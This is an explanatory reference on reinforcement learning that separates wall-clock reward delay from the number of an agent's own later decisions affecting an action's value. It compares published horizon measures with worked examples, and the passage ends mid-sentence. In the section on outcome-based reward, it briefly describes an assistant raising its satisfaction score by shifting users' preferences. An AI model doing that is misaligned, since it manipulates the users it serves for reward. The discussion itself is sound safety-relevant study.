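# Wall-clock delay and causal chain length in outcome-based reward

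## How reward trains a policy, and what an episode is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a score, called the reward, for how things went, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Engineers have used it on board games and robots, and since 2022 they have used it at scale on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The score can arrive long after the program acts. A model that forecasts an election gets its score when the votes are counted, perhaps weeks later. A model that runs an advertising campaign also waits weeks, but it keeps making decisions during that time, and its early decisions succeed only if the later ones are sound. People call both tasks "long-horizon". Whether the two tasks train a program in the same way depends on the calculation that turns reward into changes in behaviour.

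### Policy, reward and return

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The *agent* is the program that makes decisions, and the *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with. Each decision is an *action*, after which the agent may receive a *reward*, a single number. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does, and learning means changing that rule. A policy usually gives each action a probability, such as a 70% chance of going left in a particular situation.

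In a language model, the policy is the model itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the situation, or *state*, as the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far, and the action as the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one.

Researchers cut the agent's experience into *episodes*. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. An episode ends, the environment resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. Within an episode, training reinforces each action according to its *return*, the sum of the rewards from that action onwards:

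$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. (The textbook numbers the same reward $t+1$, but the difference is only notation.) The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies ahead. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return. At γ = 0.99 it adds about 0.90, and at γ = 1 it counts in full. Discounting can also keep the return finite in a task that never ends, where an undiscounted sum can grow without limit. For example, a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1. Tasks that end don't have this problem, so a designer can set γ to 1.

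With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the textbook calls such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes "farsighted". Both words describe the quantity that training maximises. The value of γ does not determine whether the trained policy chooses as though the far future mattered.

### The update

The simplest way to turn returns into learning is a *policy gradient* method that Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The agent plays out an episode, the trainer computes the return for every action in it, and the policy's parameters θ (in a language model, its billions of adjustable weights) move as follows:

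$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, $a_t$, in state $s_t$. The gradient of that probability's logarithm is a direction in which to move the parameters to make the same action more likely in the same state. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the action's current probability. Without that division, a frequent action would be reinforced more merely because it came up often. The step size α scales how far the parameters move at each update.

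The bracket sets the sign and strength of the update. $G_t$ is the return that followed the action, and $b(s_t)$ is the *baseline*, typically an estimate of the return expected from that state. The action becomes more likely if the return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this procedure "reward-weighted maximum likelihood", which is a fair description because the program learns to imitate its own past actions in proportion to how well they turned out.

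Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the average policy update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. The probabilities of all the available actions must sum to 1, so a nudge that makes one action more likely makes others less likely. These nudges cancel when averaged over the actions the policy might take, so multiplying them all by the same baseline adds zero in expectation. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are, often by a lot.

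Suppose a policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. The baseline is 0.4 and α is 0.1. If the agent picks A and the return is 1, the gradient is 0.5 and the return minus the baseline is 0.6, so the parameter rises by 0.03 and the probability of A goes from 50% to about 50.7%. If the agent instead picks B and the return is 0, the gradient is −0.5 and the return minus the baseline is −0.4, so the parameter rises by 0.02. Each episode changes the policy very little, so learning takes many episodes.

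None of this uses wall-clock time. The subscript $t$ counts decisions, and in the textbook's words "the time steps need not refer to fixed intervals of real time". Two logs with identical states, actions and rewards produce the same update from the same starting parameters and γ, even if one took ten seconds to record and the other three weeks. REINFORCE needs the complete return, so the trainer applies it after the episode is over.

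Calendar time can still affect training if the designer includes it in the log. The agent's observations may include today's date, so the policy can respond to it. Or the designer may record one step per day whether or not the agent acts, so γ discounts a reward further with each day of waiting.

The number of steps also depends on what is counted as a step. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), a widely used formulation for language models treats every token as an action. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) counts both turns, such as a tool call or a final reply, and the tokens within them. The same afternoon's work might be six steps when counted in turns and nine thousand when counted in tokens.

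### One decision or many

In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward that none of its later actions affects. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.) A newsagent ordering tomorrow's papers faces nearly this problem. She looks at the forecast and the day of the week, picks a number, and finds out the following evening how many copies sold. Unsold copies go back to the distributor, so they don't affect her next order. She can keep improving for years, but she only needs to learn which order suits which kind of day.

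In a *sequential decision problem*, an action changes the situations the agent will meet next. For someone driving across a city to catch a train, the value of the first left turn depends on the rest of the drive. The turn may lead to a quick route along the river, but only if the driver then takes the right bridge. Reinforcement learning therefore defines the value of an action as the expected return from taking it and then following a given policy, so the same turn has a different value for a driver who knows the bridges than for one who doesn't.

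The return formula covers both cases. For the newsagent, it reduces to its first term, $G_t = r_t$, once each order has its own sales figure. According to the textbook chapter, if every action influences only its own immediate reward, a myopic agent can maximise the long-run total by maximising each reward separately. That method would work poorly for the driver, because the turn that looks best at the junction can lead into a one-way system.

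The newsagent waits a day for her result and the driver may need only forty minutes. The longer wait goes with the simpler problem.

### Outcome-based and process-based reward

A trainer also has to decide what to compute the reward from. *Outcome-based* reward comes from what happened after the agent acted, such as whether the papers sold or the program passed its tests. *Process-based* reward comes from a judgement of the action itself. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic problems, where the actions are lines of working and the outcome is the final number. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of them wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written working got 22.3% wrong. The models differed more in their working. Among solutions with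 the right answer, faulty steps such as "there are 2 days in a day" appeared in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's.

Arithmetic is a mild case, because bad working seldom leads to a right answer. Uesato and colleagues expect a wider gap where undesirable behaviour improves the outcome. In their example, an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction could raise its score by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, a later shift in their preferences does not add to the reward for the action that caused it.

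Process-based reward can still take the future into account. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method in which an overseer adds approval for steps that seem useful for the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, so the agent's reward for a step does not depend on how the step turns out. Neither process-based nor outcome-based reward is necessarily fast or slow. A test suite can return an outcome in a second, while an editor may take a month to judge a paragraph. The two kinds of reward are also less distinct in practice, since a person asked to rate a single step may judge it by its results without saying so.

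### What language-model training does

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. In many setups, the model gets one reward at the end of the episode and zero before it. If the last step is $T$, the return for an action at step $t$ is then $\gamma^{T-t} r_T$. When γ = 1, this equals $r_T$ for every action in the episode. A smaller γ would reduce the return at the start of a long response more than at the start of a short one, and so favour brevity. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has explored this.

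Agents that work over many turns are commonly rewarded only at the end. *EPO* (2025) trains language-model agents in two text-based simulations, one of household chores and one of elementary science, with a final reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. All turns share this reward, without discounting. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, only the last token of the whole interaction carries a reward.

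Suppose an agent asked to buy a train ticket searches the timetable, opens an irrelevant page about luggage, then buys the right ticket and earns a reward of 1. All three actions have a return of 1. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm, runs the same request several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. If half the runs succeed, the baseline is 0.5, and GRPO reinforces every action in this run, including opening the luggage page, with the same weight of 0.5 before rescaling. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, warn that this uniform treatment can reinforce ineffective actions and destabilise training.

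An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return from each step. The baseline can then differ from step to step, so actions with the same return can be strengthened or weakened by different amounts. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions a reward should strengthen or weaken, and a single reward at the end provides very little information for solving it.

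Since the reward is shared across an episode, it matters where the episode stops. For a chatbot's answer, Yang and colleagues take it to be one complete response. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety organisation, offers a more general definition: an episode is the set of actions that share reward with one another. It need not coincide with a transcript. If a model does a piece of work and then, in the same conversation, checks that work for mistakes and earns a separate reward for the checking, there are two episodes. Several transcripts can also feed into one shared reward, and then they make up one episode between them. (A different notion, the "incentivized episode", goes by which consequences the training actually puts pressure on a model to optimise, and the two need not agree.)

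An episode, defined by shared reward, has no fixed length in days. It can contain a thousand actions and end within a minute, or contain a single action whose reward takes a long time to arrive. The election forecaster, for example, gives one answer, and the reward arrives three weeks later and enters the update with γ = 1. Does that delay train the agent to look three weeks ahead?

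## Delay and chain length defined and told apart

The election forecaster waits three weeks for its reward, and nothing it does in the meantime can change whether its forecast was right. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish this situation, which behavioural psychologists call delayed reinforcement, from one where the outcome is late because success needs further actions from the agent. In their key-to-door task, the agent must collect a key so that it can open a door later, and it gets no reward for the key until it uses it on the door.

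A delay with a short causal chain and a delay with a long one can look the same in a training log, with an early action, a long run of zeros and then a reward. They differ in whether the agent's decisions during that run matter. Pignatelli and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed formal way to diagnose delayed effects, and published measures of horizon count several different things. *Chain length* is this reference's own term for the count of later decisions developed below.

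### Counting the decisions that matter

A first attempt at defining chain length uses a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) defines a directed path as a sequence of distinct points, each with an arrow to the next. Chain length could then be the number of the agent's own decisions on the directed paths from an action to its reward. This works for the driver catching a train, because her first turn determines which junction she meets next, that junction influences her next turn, and so on to the station.

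The path count fails in the example of the key and the door. Suppose the agent first takes the key or leaves it, and then tries the door or walks past. The reward is 1 if it has the key and tries the door, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the current policy always tries the door, whether or not the agent has the key. The key and the attempt both have arrows to the door's opening, but the key doesn't influence the attempt, so no arrow connects them and the path count is 0. Yet the key's value depends on the attempt, because the key would be worthless if the policy changed to walking past.

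The path count also varies with habits that don't affect the task. An agent that checks its pocket before trying the door has a path through that decision, so its count would be 1, even though the key is worth exactly as much to it as to an agent that doesn't check.

A better definition looks at what a change of policy would do. The chain length of an action is the number of the agent's own later decisions at which a change of policy would change the effect of that action on reward. The effect is the difference in expected reward between the action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, when the agent follows the same policy π afterwards:

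$$\Delta(a, a') = \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a), \pi] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a'), \pi]$$

$R$ is the reward, or sum of rewards, that training credits to the action. The notation $do(a)$ means that someone sets the action to $a$, rather than just observing the occasions when the agent chose it. A later decision counts toward the chain length if changing the agent's rule at that decision alone changes Δ for some pair of actions. If the agent tries the door with probability $q$, its expected reward is $q$ with the key and 0 without it, so Δ = $q$. Changing the rule at the door changes $q$, so the key has a chain length of 1. For the newsagent, no later order enters Δ, so the chain length is 0.

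The closest published idea is *strategic reliance*, which Koller and Milch (2001) introduced for games in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. One decision relies on another if changing only the rule for the second can make an optimal rule for the first stop being optimal. In one of their cases, two players move at the same time and each player's payoff depends on both moves. Each decision relies on the other although no directed path connects them, as with the key and the door. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) restates the definition for causal models.

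Chain length is more inclusive because it reflects changes in the size of an effect even when the best action stays the same. Suppose a follow-up call would double the value of any order that a first email brings in. The same email wording is best with or without the call, so the email does not strategically rely on the call. But the call doubles the difference in value between good and bad wording, and the size of the policy update depends on that difference.

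Only later decisions count, because earlier ones are settled by the time the agent acts. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) describes two taxis that choose in turn between waiting outside an expensive hotel and a cheap one. The first taxi would benefit from knowing the second's policy, but the second does not need to know the first's because it can see where the first has stopped.

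A decision should count toward chain length if it affects the outcome under some policy for the remaining decisions. For example, if an agent has two chances to open the door and is certain to use the second, changing its rule for the first makes no difference, but both should count. Read strictly, this test also counts every moment at which the agent could throw the key away. A useful count leaves out options that no policy in training would take, so chain length is partly a judgement about the task.

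### One sales agent, four cases

In this example, a language model sells office furniture by email, and its reward depends on the result. The table gives the wall-clock delay and chain length for the opening message in each of four cases.

| | Reward the same day | Reward after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **No later decision matters** | One reply, which the customer rates at once. Delay: seconds. Chain length: 0. | One email, with news of the order three weeks later. Delay: three weeks. Chain length: 0. |
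| **Later decisions matter** | A negotiation in which the agent sends forty messages in an afternoon. Delay: about four hours. Chain length: up to 39. | The same forty messages over three weeks. Delay: three weeks. Chain length: up to 39. |

Each action in a task has its own delay and chain length. In the afternoon negotiation, the last message has a chain length of 0, and its reward may arrive within minutes. The opening message has a chain length of up to 39, rather than exactly 39, because some later messages may not affect whether it helps. For example, an early discount helps only if the agent later asks for a larger order in exchange, but a note confirming the delivery address probably doesn't affect whether the discount helps.

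The single email has a chain length of 0 only if the agent has no further dealings with that customer. If the agent also decides a week later whether to send a reminder, and the reminder makes the first email's wording less important, the chain length is 1 and the delay is still three weeks.

If the customer sends the same replies, the fast and slow negotiations produce the same record of messages and rewards. They also have the same credit assignment problem, because a sale doesn't show which of the forty messages won the customer over. The single email doesn't have this problem, however long the order takes, because there is only one message to credit.

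### What happens during the wait

Some delays begin after the outcome is settled. Suppose a customer signs on 3 March, and the accounts department sends the month's sales to the trainer on the 31st. Nothing the agent does after the signature can change that sale, so the reporting lag adds 28 days of delay but does not lengthen the causal chain. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes this kind of delay, in reward collection, from delays in observation and execution, which change the agent's problem while it is acting. An agent with delayed observations has to choose based on an old situation, and an agent with delayed execution chooses an action that will apply in a future one. With delayed reward collection, the learner has to match each reward to the right earlier step.

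A slow physical process differs from a reporting lag because the outcome is still undecided during the delay. Suppose an agent chooses a variety of wheat, and the farm weighs the harvest five months later. If the agent makes no other decisions about the field, its choice has a chain length of 0, just as it would with a reporting lag. If the agent also decides each week, for twenty weeks, how much to water, and some varieties benefit more from water than others, then the value of the choice depends on the watering, and the chain length can reach 20. If water adds the same amount to every variety's yield, the chain length is still 0, even though watering affects the harvest. A slow process also gives frost and pests time to affect the crop, so the final reward may be a noisier measure of how good the original choice was.

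The log may show little of this, because each step is a decision, not a length of time, and five months of growth can pass within one step.

Step delay can also be much longer than the causal chain, when a log contains many steps that don't affect the outcome. Between sending one email and hearing about the order, the sales agent may answer 500 questions from other customers. If those answers share an episode with the email, the step delay is 500 and the email's chain length is 0. Pignatelli and colleagues give a similar example, a small maze in which only the first move affects the return.

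Such steps can still make learning harder. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most credit assignment methods use recency as a guide, so they may reinforce the actions closest to the outcome when only a much earlier one was responsible. In the sales example, the trainer could avoid this by treating the email and its order as a separate episode. That would remove the 500 irrelevant steps from the calculation without shortening the three-week wait.

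### Other people and copies of the model

Koller and Milch describe Alice, who is thinking of building a patio. It would be worth more with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. Alice considers poisoning the tree. If Bob notices that it is getting sick, he can call a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build.

How much Alice gains from the poison depends on Bob's decision and on her own later decision about the patio, because she needs a patio to enjoy the view from it. Only her own later decision counts toward chain length, so the poisoning has a chain length of 1. Bob's response may matter just as much to the result, but a reward that trains Alice does not train Bob, so he is part of the environment she learns in. The same is true of the furniture customer, whose manager may take two weeks to approve the order. Their decisions add delay and uncertainty but do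 not add to the agent's chain length.

Suppose one copy of a model writes an offer on Monday, another copy handles the customer's objections on Tuesday, and a single reward for the sale trains the weights that both copies use. Because an update changes how both copies behave, Tuesday's decisions belong to the same policy as Monday's and count towards the offer's chain length. If an older version of the model that training no longer changes handled the objections, it would be in Bob's position.

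*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, treats the division of credit among collaborating agents as a separate level from the division among turns. For chain length, the number of running programs is less important than whether the same training changes their decisions. (Copies with separate rewards raise a further problem, because one copy's action may then influence a reward that is credited only to the other.)

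### One answer or 2,000 tokens

When a language model receives one reward for a 2,000-token answer, the chain length depends on what counts as a decision. If the whole answer is one decision, its chain length is 0. If each token is a decision, the first token has a chain length of up to 1,999, even though the model may finish the answer in less than a minute.

Researchers use both descriptions, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the bandit view and the token-level view. *From r to Q* (2024) has a separate notation for each.

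Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that the usual setup for training models on reasoning problems amounts to a contextual bandit. Each new state is just the previous text plus one token, and the environment contributes nothing until the answer is complete, so writing an answer is equivalent to choosing one from an enormous set of possible answers. GRPO also treats the answer as a unit, because it gives every token equal credit. In experiments that included grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle called Countdown, repeated supervised training on the model's own answers, which a checker had sorted into correct and incorrect, performed comparably to GRPO.

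That result is good evidence that training on such tasks can treat the answer as a unit. Within the answer, though, earlier tokens can still depend on later ones. For example, a proof that opens with "suppose the opposite" succeeds only if later lines reach a contradiction.

A sensible convention is to count a new decision each time the agent receives something new from its environment. A single answer is then one decision, however long it is. The forty-message negotiation is still forty decisions, because the customer replies between messages, and an agent that chose them all in advance could not respond to those replies. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on assigning credit to single turns, similarly divides an agent's work at its tool calls. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes a training method that first sets how much credit an action deserves, regardless of its number of tokens, and then spreads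 that credit over the tokens. Chain length here counts messages, answers and tool calls, unless the text specifies tokens.

### Forty emails and one monthly total

Now suppose the sales agent writes to forty unrelated customers in a month, one email each, and its only reward is the month's total number of orders. All forty emails shape that reward, and the log contains forty decisions in a single episode. Yet each email has a chain length of 0. The total is a sum,

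$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{40},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if email $i$ wins an order and 0 if it doesn't. A better policy for email 2 raises the expected total by the same amount whichever wording the agent chose for email 1. It therefore cancels out of the difference Δ between the wordings of email 1.

The total makes credit assignment much noisier. Suppose each email wins an order with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The variance of a single result is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its standard deviation is 0.3 orders. The other 39 emails add a variance of 39 × 0.09 = 3.51, a standard deviation of about 1.87 orders. A baseline can subtract their average contribution of 3.9 orders but not this noise. If a better wording raises one email's probability of an order from 0.10 to 0.15, training has to detect an average difference of 0.05 orders despite the noise.

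If the baseline is the expected total of 4 orders, an email that won an order becomes less likely whenever the other 39 bring in two or fewer, which happens about 24% of the time. An email that won nothing becomes more likely whenever the others bring in five or more, which happens about 35% of the time. These errors average out over many months. But the variance of the total is forty times that of one email's own result, so the agent needs roughly forty times as many emails to learn the effect of a wording equally well.

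Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, study a similar problem, with online advertising as one of their examples. In each round a learner chooses an option, then sees only the sum of the earlier rewards that have just arrived. Their algorithm repeats one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving in that stretch come from it. They prove that when the delays have a known and sufficiently small limit, the worst-case loss grows at the same rate as it would if each late reward were labeled with the option that produced it.

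The sales agent could do something similar by using one wording throughout March and the other throughout April. The expected totals would be 4 and 6, and the gap of 2 is about the same size as the random variation. The two totals are as informative as forty labelled results for each wording. The approach is less useful to an agent that tailors every email to its reader, because it has no single option to repeat.

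The emails' chain length of 0 depends on how their results combine. Koller and Milch allow a payoff to be a sum of separate parts, and whoever makes a decision needs to consider only the parts it can influence. A diagram with forty separate sales figures shows no email relying on another. If the diagram instead has a single total with forty arrows leading into it, their graphical test flags every pair of emails, because it checks only whether some problem with the same arrows would involve reliance.

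A bonus scheme would be such a problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if the month brings at least ten orders and 0 otherwise. An order from the first email changes the reward only if the other 39 emails bring exactly nine orders. The chance of that is about 0.9% if each email has a 10% success rate, and about 13% if each has a 20% success rate. The value of the first email now depends on the agent's policy for all the later ones, and its chain length is 39.

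## What existing measures of horizon count

No published measure of horizon is meant to count an agent's own later decisions, but one of them might do so anyway. Two small tasks can be used to check this. In both, the agent acts T times and gets its only reward after the last action, so the step delay is the same, but the chain lengths differ.

The umbrella task comes from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a set of diagnostic problems from DeepMind. In this task "only the first decision matters", and up to a hundred steps of distraction follow it. In a simple version, the agent sees the forecast in the morning and either takes an umbrella or leaves it. It then makes T − 1 choices that affect nothing, and in the evening it gets a reward of 1 if the umbrella decision suited the weather and 0 if it didn't. The umbrella decision has a chain length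 of 0.

The other is the key-and-door task with T − 2 idle choices added between the two decisions. Taking the key still has a chain length of 1.

### Credit assignment length

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, wanted to separate an agent's memory from its ability to assign credit, so they defined a length for each. The credit assignment length of a history $h_{1:t}$, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, is

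$$c(h_{1:t};\pi) = \min\{\,n : \exists\, a^* \in A^*,\ G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a^*) > G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a')\ \text{ for all } a' \notin A^*\,\}$$

Here $A^*$ is the set of actions with the highest expected return if the agent follows policy π afterwards, and $G_n^\pi$ is the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards, starting with the immediate one. $c$ is the smallest number of rewards that must be summed for a best action to have a strictly higher expected total than every worse one. A policy's credit assignment length is the largest value of $c$ among the histories it meets, and a task's is the smallest credit assignment length among its optimal policies.

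In the umbrella task, the first T − 1 rewards are zero whatever the agent did in the morning, so $c$ = T. The same is true of the key task. Ni and colleagues calculated $c$ for more than two dozen published tasks, and their table lists T for both Umbrella Length and Key-to-Door. They also point out that any task with a single reward at the end has a credit assignment length of T under every policy, so the measure can't distinguish a wait from a chain of decisions.

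The credit assignment length can also be small when the causal chain is long. Ni and colleagues built a maze with a corridor that ends in a T-junction, with the goal in one of the two arms. In the passive version, the agent learns which arm holds the goal before it moves. It then has to walk the whole corridor without delay and turn the correct way. It receives a small penalty for each step on which it is behind schedule, so a wrong first move lowers the first reward, and the credit assignment length is 1. But the first move is worth much more if the agent goes on to reach the junction and turn the correct way, so its chain length is T − 1.

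In the active version, the clue is one step to the left of the start, away from the corridor. Fetching it brings no reward until the last step, so the credit assignment length is T. The chain length is still T − 1.

Ni and colleagues trained some agents on these mazes with an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary of the past. They trained others with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can look back over its whole input. In the passive maze, the transformer agents succeeded at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds failed at 250. The transformer agents could remember a clue for 1,500 steps, but they could not learn that it was worth fetching in a maze of 250. Transformers did have an advantage at lengths of around 100. Adding layers also helped up to about that length,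 though four layers did no better than two.

These were small networks trained from scratch in 2023, so the particular lengths are out of date. Comparing the mazes is still useful because they have the same chain length but differ in how soon the agent can tell from a reward that its first move was good. The agents learned by temporal-difference methods, which pass estimates of value back along the episode one step at a time. Ni and colleagues note that credit assignment length counts how many of these steps the information has to travel. A long step delay therefore makes learning harder for these agents, even when no later decision matters.

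Credit assignment length doesn't depend on calendar time. The sales agent's single email has a length of 1 if the order is logged on the same step, even if news of the order takes three weeks to arrive. If 500 unrelated answers come before the order is logged in the same episode, the length is 501. The opening message of the forty-message negotiation has a length of 40, whether the negotiation takes an afternoon or three weeks.

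Credit assignment length doesn't account for noise either, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each of the 99 idle choices in a 100-step umbrella task also adds +1 or −1 to the reward at random. The day's total reward then has a standard deviation of about 10, and the umbrella changes it by only 1. This noise makes learning much harder, but the credit assignment length is still 100.

### The effective horizon

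A different measure starts from the difficulty of learning. Reinforcement learning programs explore largely at random, and in the worst case they have to try almost every possible sequence of actions. With A actions to choose from at each of T steps, there are $A^T$ sequences. Yet these programs master many long games. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, explain this with a very simple algorithm, which they call Greedy Over Random Policy. It works as follows:

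1. From the current step, try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends. Do this $m$ times and average the returns.
3. Commit to the first action of the best sequence, move to the next step and start again.

The procedure uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience, which equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. The *effective horizon* is the exponent, with $k$ chosen to make it as small as possible:

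$$H = \min_k \,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of random playouts that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. So $H$ combines steps of lookahead with a term for sampling.

If the weather is always wet, the umbrella task needs one step of lookahead and one playout per action, because random choices for the rest of the day can't change the result. So $H = 1$ however long the day is.

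One step of lookahead is also enough for the key and the door. If the agent takes the key, random play tries the door half the time and earns the reward, but without the key it never earns anything. A single playout per action therefore gives an even chance of picking correctly, which meets the definition, so $H$ = 1. The extra decision requires more playouts only if the trainer wants to be surer. With five playouts per action, the chance that at least one of the playouts after taking the key opens the door is about 97%.

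That definition covers only deterministic tasks, and an umbrella task with changeable weather isn't one. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced the count of playouts with a gap:

$$\bar H = \min_k \,\big(k + \log_A (1/\Delta_k^2)\big)$$

With total reward scaled between 0 and 1, $\Delta_k$ is the smallest difference in estimated value between a best action and the next best, where the estimates come from $k$ steps of lookahead followed by random play. A value of $k$ counts only if choosing the action with the highest estimate is optimal. The gap is 1 for the umbrella, so $\bar H$ = 1. It is ½ for the key, so one step of lookahead gives 1 + log₂ 4 = 3. Looking ahead to the door would widen the key's gap to 1, but then $k$ = T and the result is T, which is no lower than 3 when T is 3 or more.

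This version separates the two tasks, but it doesn't count decisions. In the sales agent example, one wording of the email wins an order 10% of the time and another wins one 15% of the time. The gap is 0.05, so $\bar H$ = 1 + log₂ 400, or about 9.6. The email has a chain length of 0 but an effective horizon three times that of the key.

Mismatches also occur in the other direction. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, each correct action adds 1 to the reward, and after a mistake the agent earns nothing more. The value of the first action depends on every later one, so its chain length is T − 1. The effective horizon is only about 1 + log_A T, because the correct first action earns more even under random play. If the trainer withholds all rewards until the end of the episode, the effective horizon stays the same, but the credit assignment length rises from 1 to T.

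A long chain produces a long effective horizon when only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, because random play then almost never finds the reward and $H$ is about T. The effective horizon depends on how easily a good first move can be recognized when the moves after it are poor. This also depends on the policy that training starts from. Laidlaw and colleagues allow a pretrained policy to replace random play. If that policy already tries the door 95% of the time, the gap formula gives about 1.15 for the key instead of 3, although the chain length is 1 in both cases.

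Good evidence supports the effective horizon as a measure of difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues compiled complete descriptions of 155 environments, most of them from video games. In about two-thirds of them, they found that looking one step ahead and assuming random play afterwards is enough to identify the best action in every state. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual amount of experience it required was 0.81. This is slightly better than the 0.77 obtained by using the amount required by DQN, another standard algorithm, as the predictor.

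### Cotra's effective horizon length

The name "effective horizon length" belongs to a third idea, from a forecast of AI progress. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her formula is

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

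$F$ is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person would in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. $P$ is the model's number of parameters, and $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of samples that a model of that size needs. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in each sample, measured in subjective seconds. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes her definition of it as the average amount of data a model has to process before the trainer can tell, at a chosen level of confidence, whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

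Because $H$ multiplies everything else, it had a large effect on the forecast. Cotra thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, and called $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate for the required computation was about $10^{31}$ operations if training needs only short horizons and about $10^{38}$ if it needs long ones.

Idle waiting adds nothing to $H$, since a model that isn't running processes no data. Suppose the sales agent processes one subjective minute of text per email, including the customer's file. At conventional statistical thresholds, telling a 15% success rate from a 10% one takes about 700 emails of each wording, or about 23 subjective hours in total. This figure is the same whether the orders arrive that evening or three weeks later. A longer wait can still raise $H$ indirectly, if it adds noise by letting more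 unrelated events affect the sale.

In some tasks, the agent acts at the beginning and the consequences then take their own course. Cotra also expected these tasks to have a shorter effective horizon length than their duration suggests, because simulating the consequences usually takes much less compute than running the model. Subjective time can also exceed calendar time. She imagines a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem while only a few hours pass on the clock.

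More decisions usually mean more data per attempt, so $H$ tends to rise with chain length, but the two can differ widely. In one of Cotra's examples, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and also to walk left for 10,000 steps, after which it gets its reward. The first step left has a chain length of 9,999. But "keep going left" is a very simple rule, and nearly all the learning is in controlling the body, where feedback is immediate. Cotra suggests averaging the horizons, weighted by how much there is to learn at each. If 99% of the learning has a horizon of 1 step and 1% has a horizon of 10,000, the average is about 101.

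*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* describes horizon length more loosely, as the length of the feedback loops in a task. Balancing a pole on one's hand gives feedback in under a second and running a company takes months or years, so by this definition their horizons could differ by a factor of up to 100 million. This makes Cotra's quantity close to wall-clock delay. A founder has a great deal to read and decide during those years, but the sales agent doesn't have three weeks' worth of work between an email and the resulting order. According to the essay, training on other tasks first, or on easier versions of the same one, can also reduce the amount of long-horizon data a model needs.

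Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) ran the main experimental test of the idea in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. At each step, their agent had to name a random handwritten digit that was independent of the other digits and of the agent's answers. They varied the training horizon $h$ from 1 to 256 by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At $h$ = 1, γ is 0 and training credits each answer only with its own reward. At $h$ = 256, γ is about 0.992, so training also credits each answer with the rewards for many later, unrelated digits.

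They showed that the noise in the policy update, measured by its variance, should be roughly

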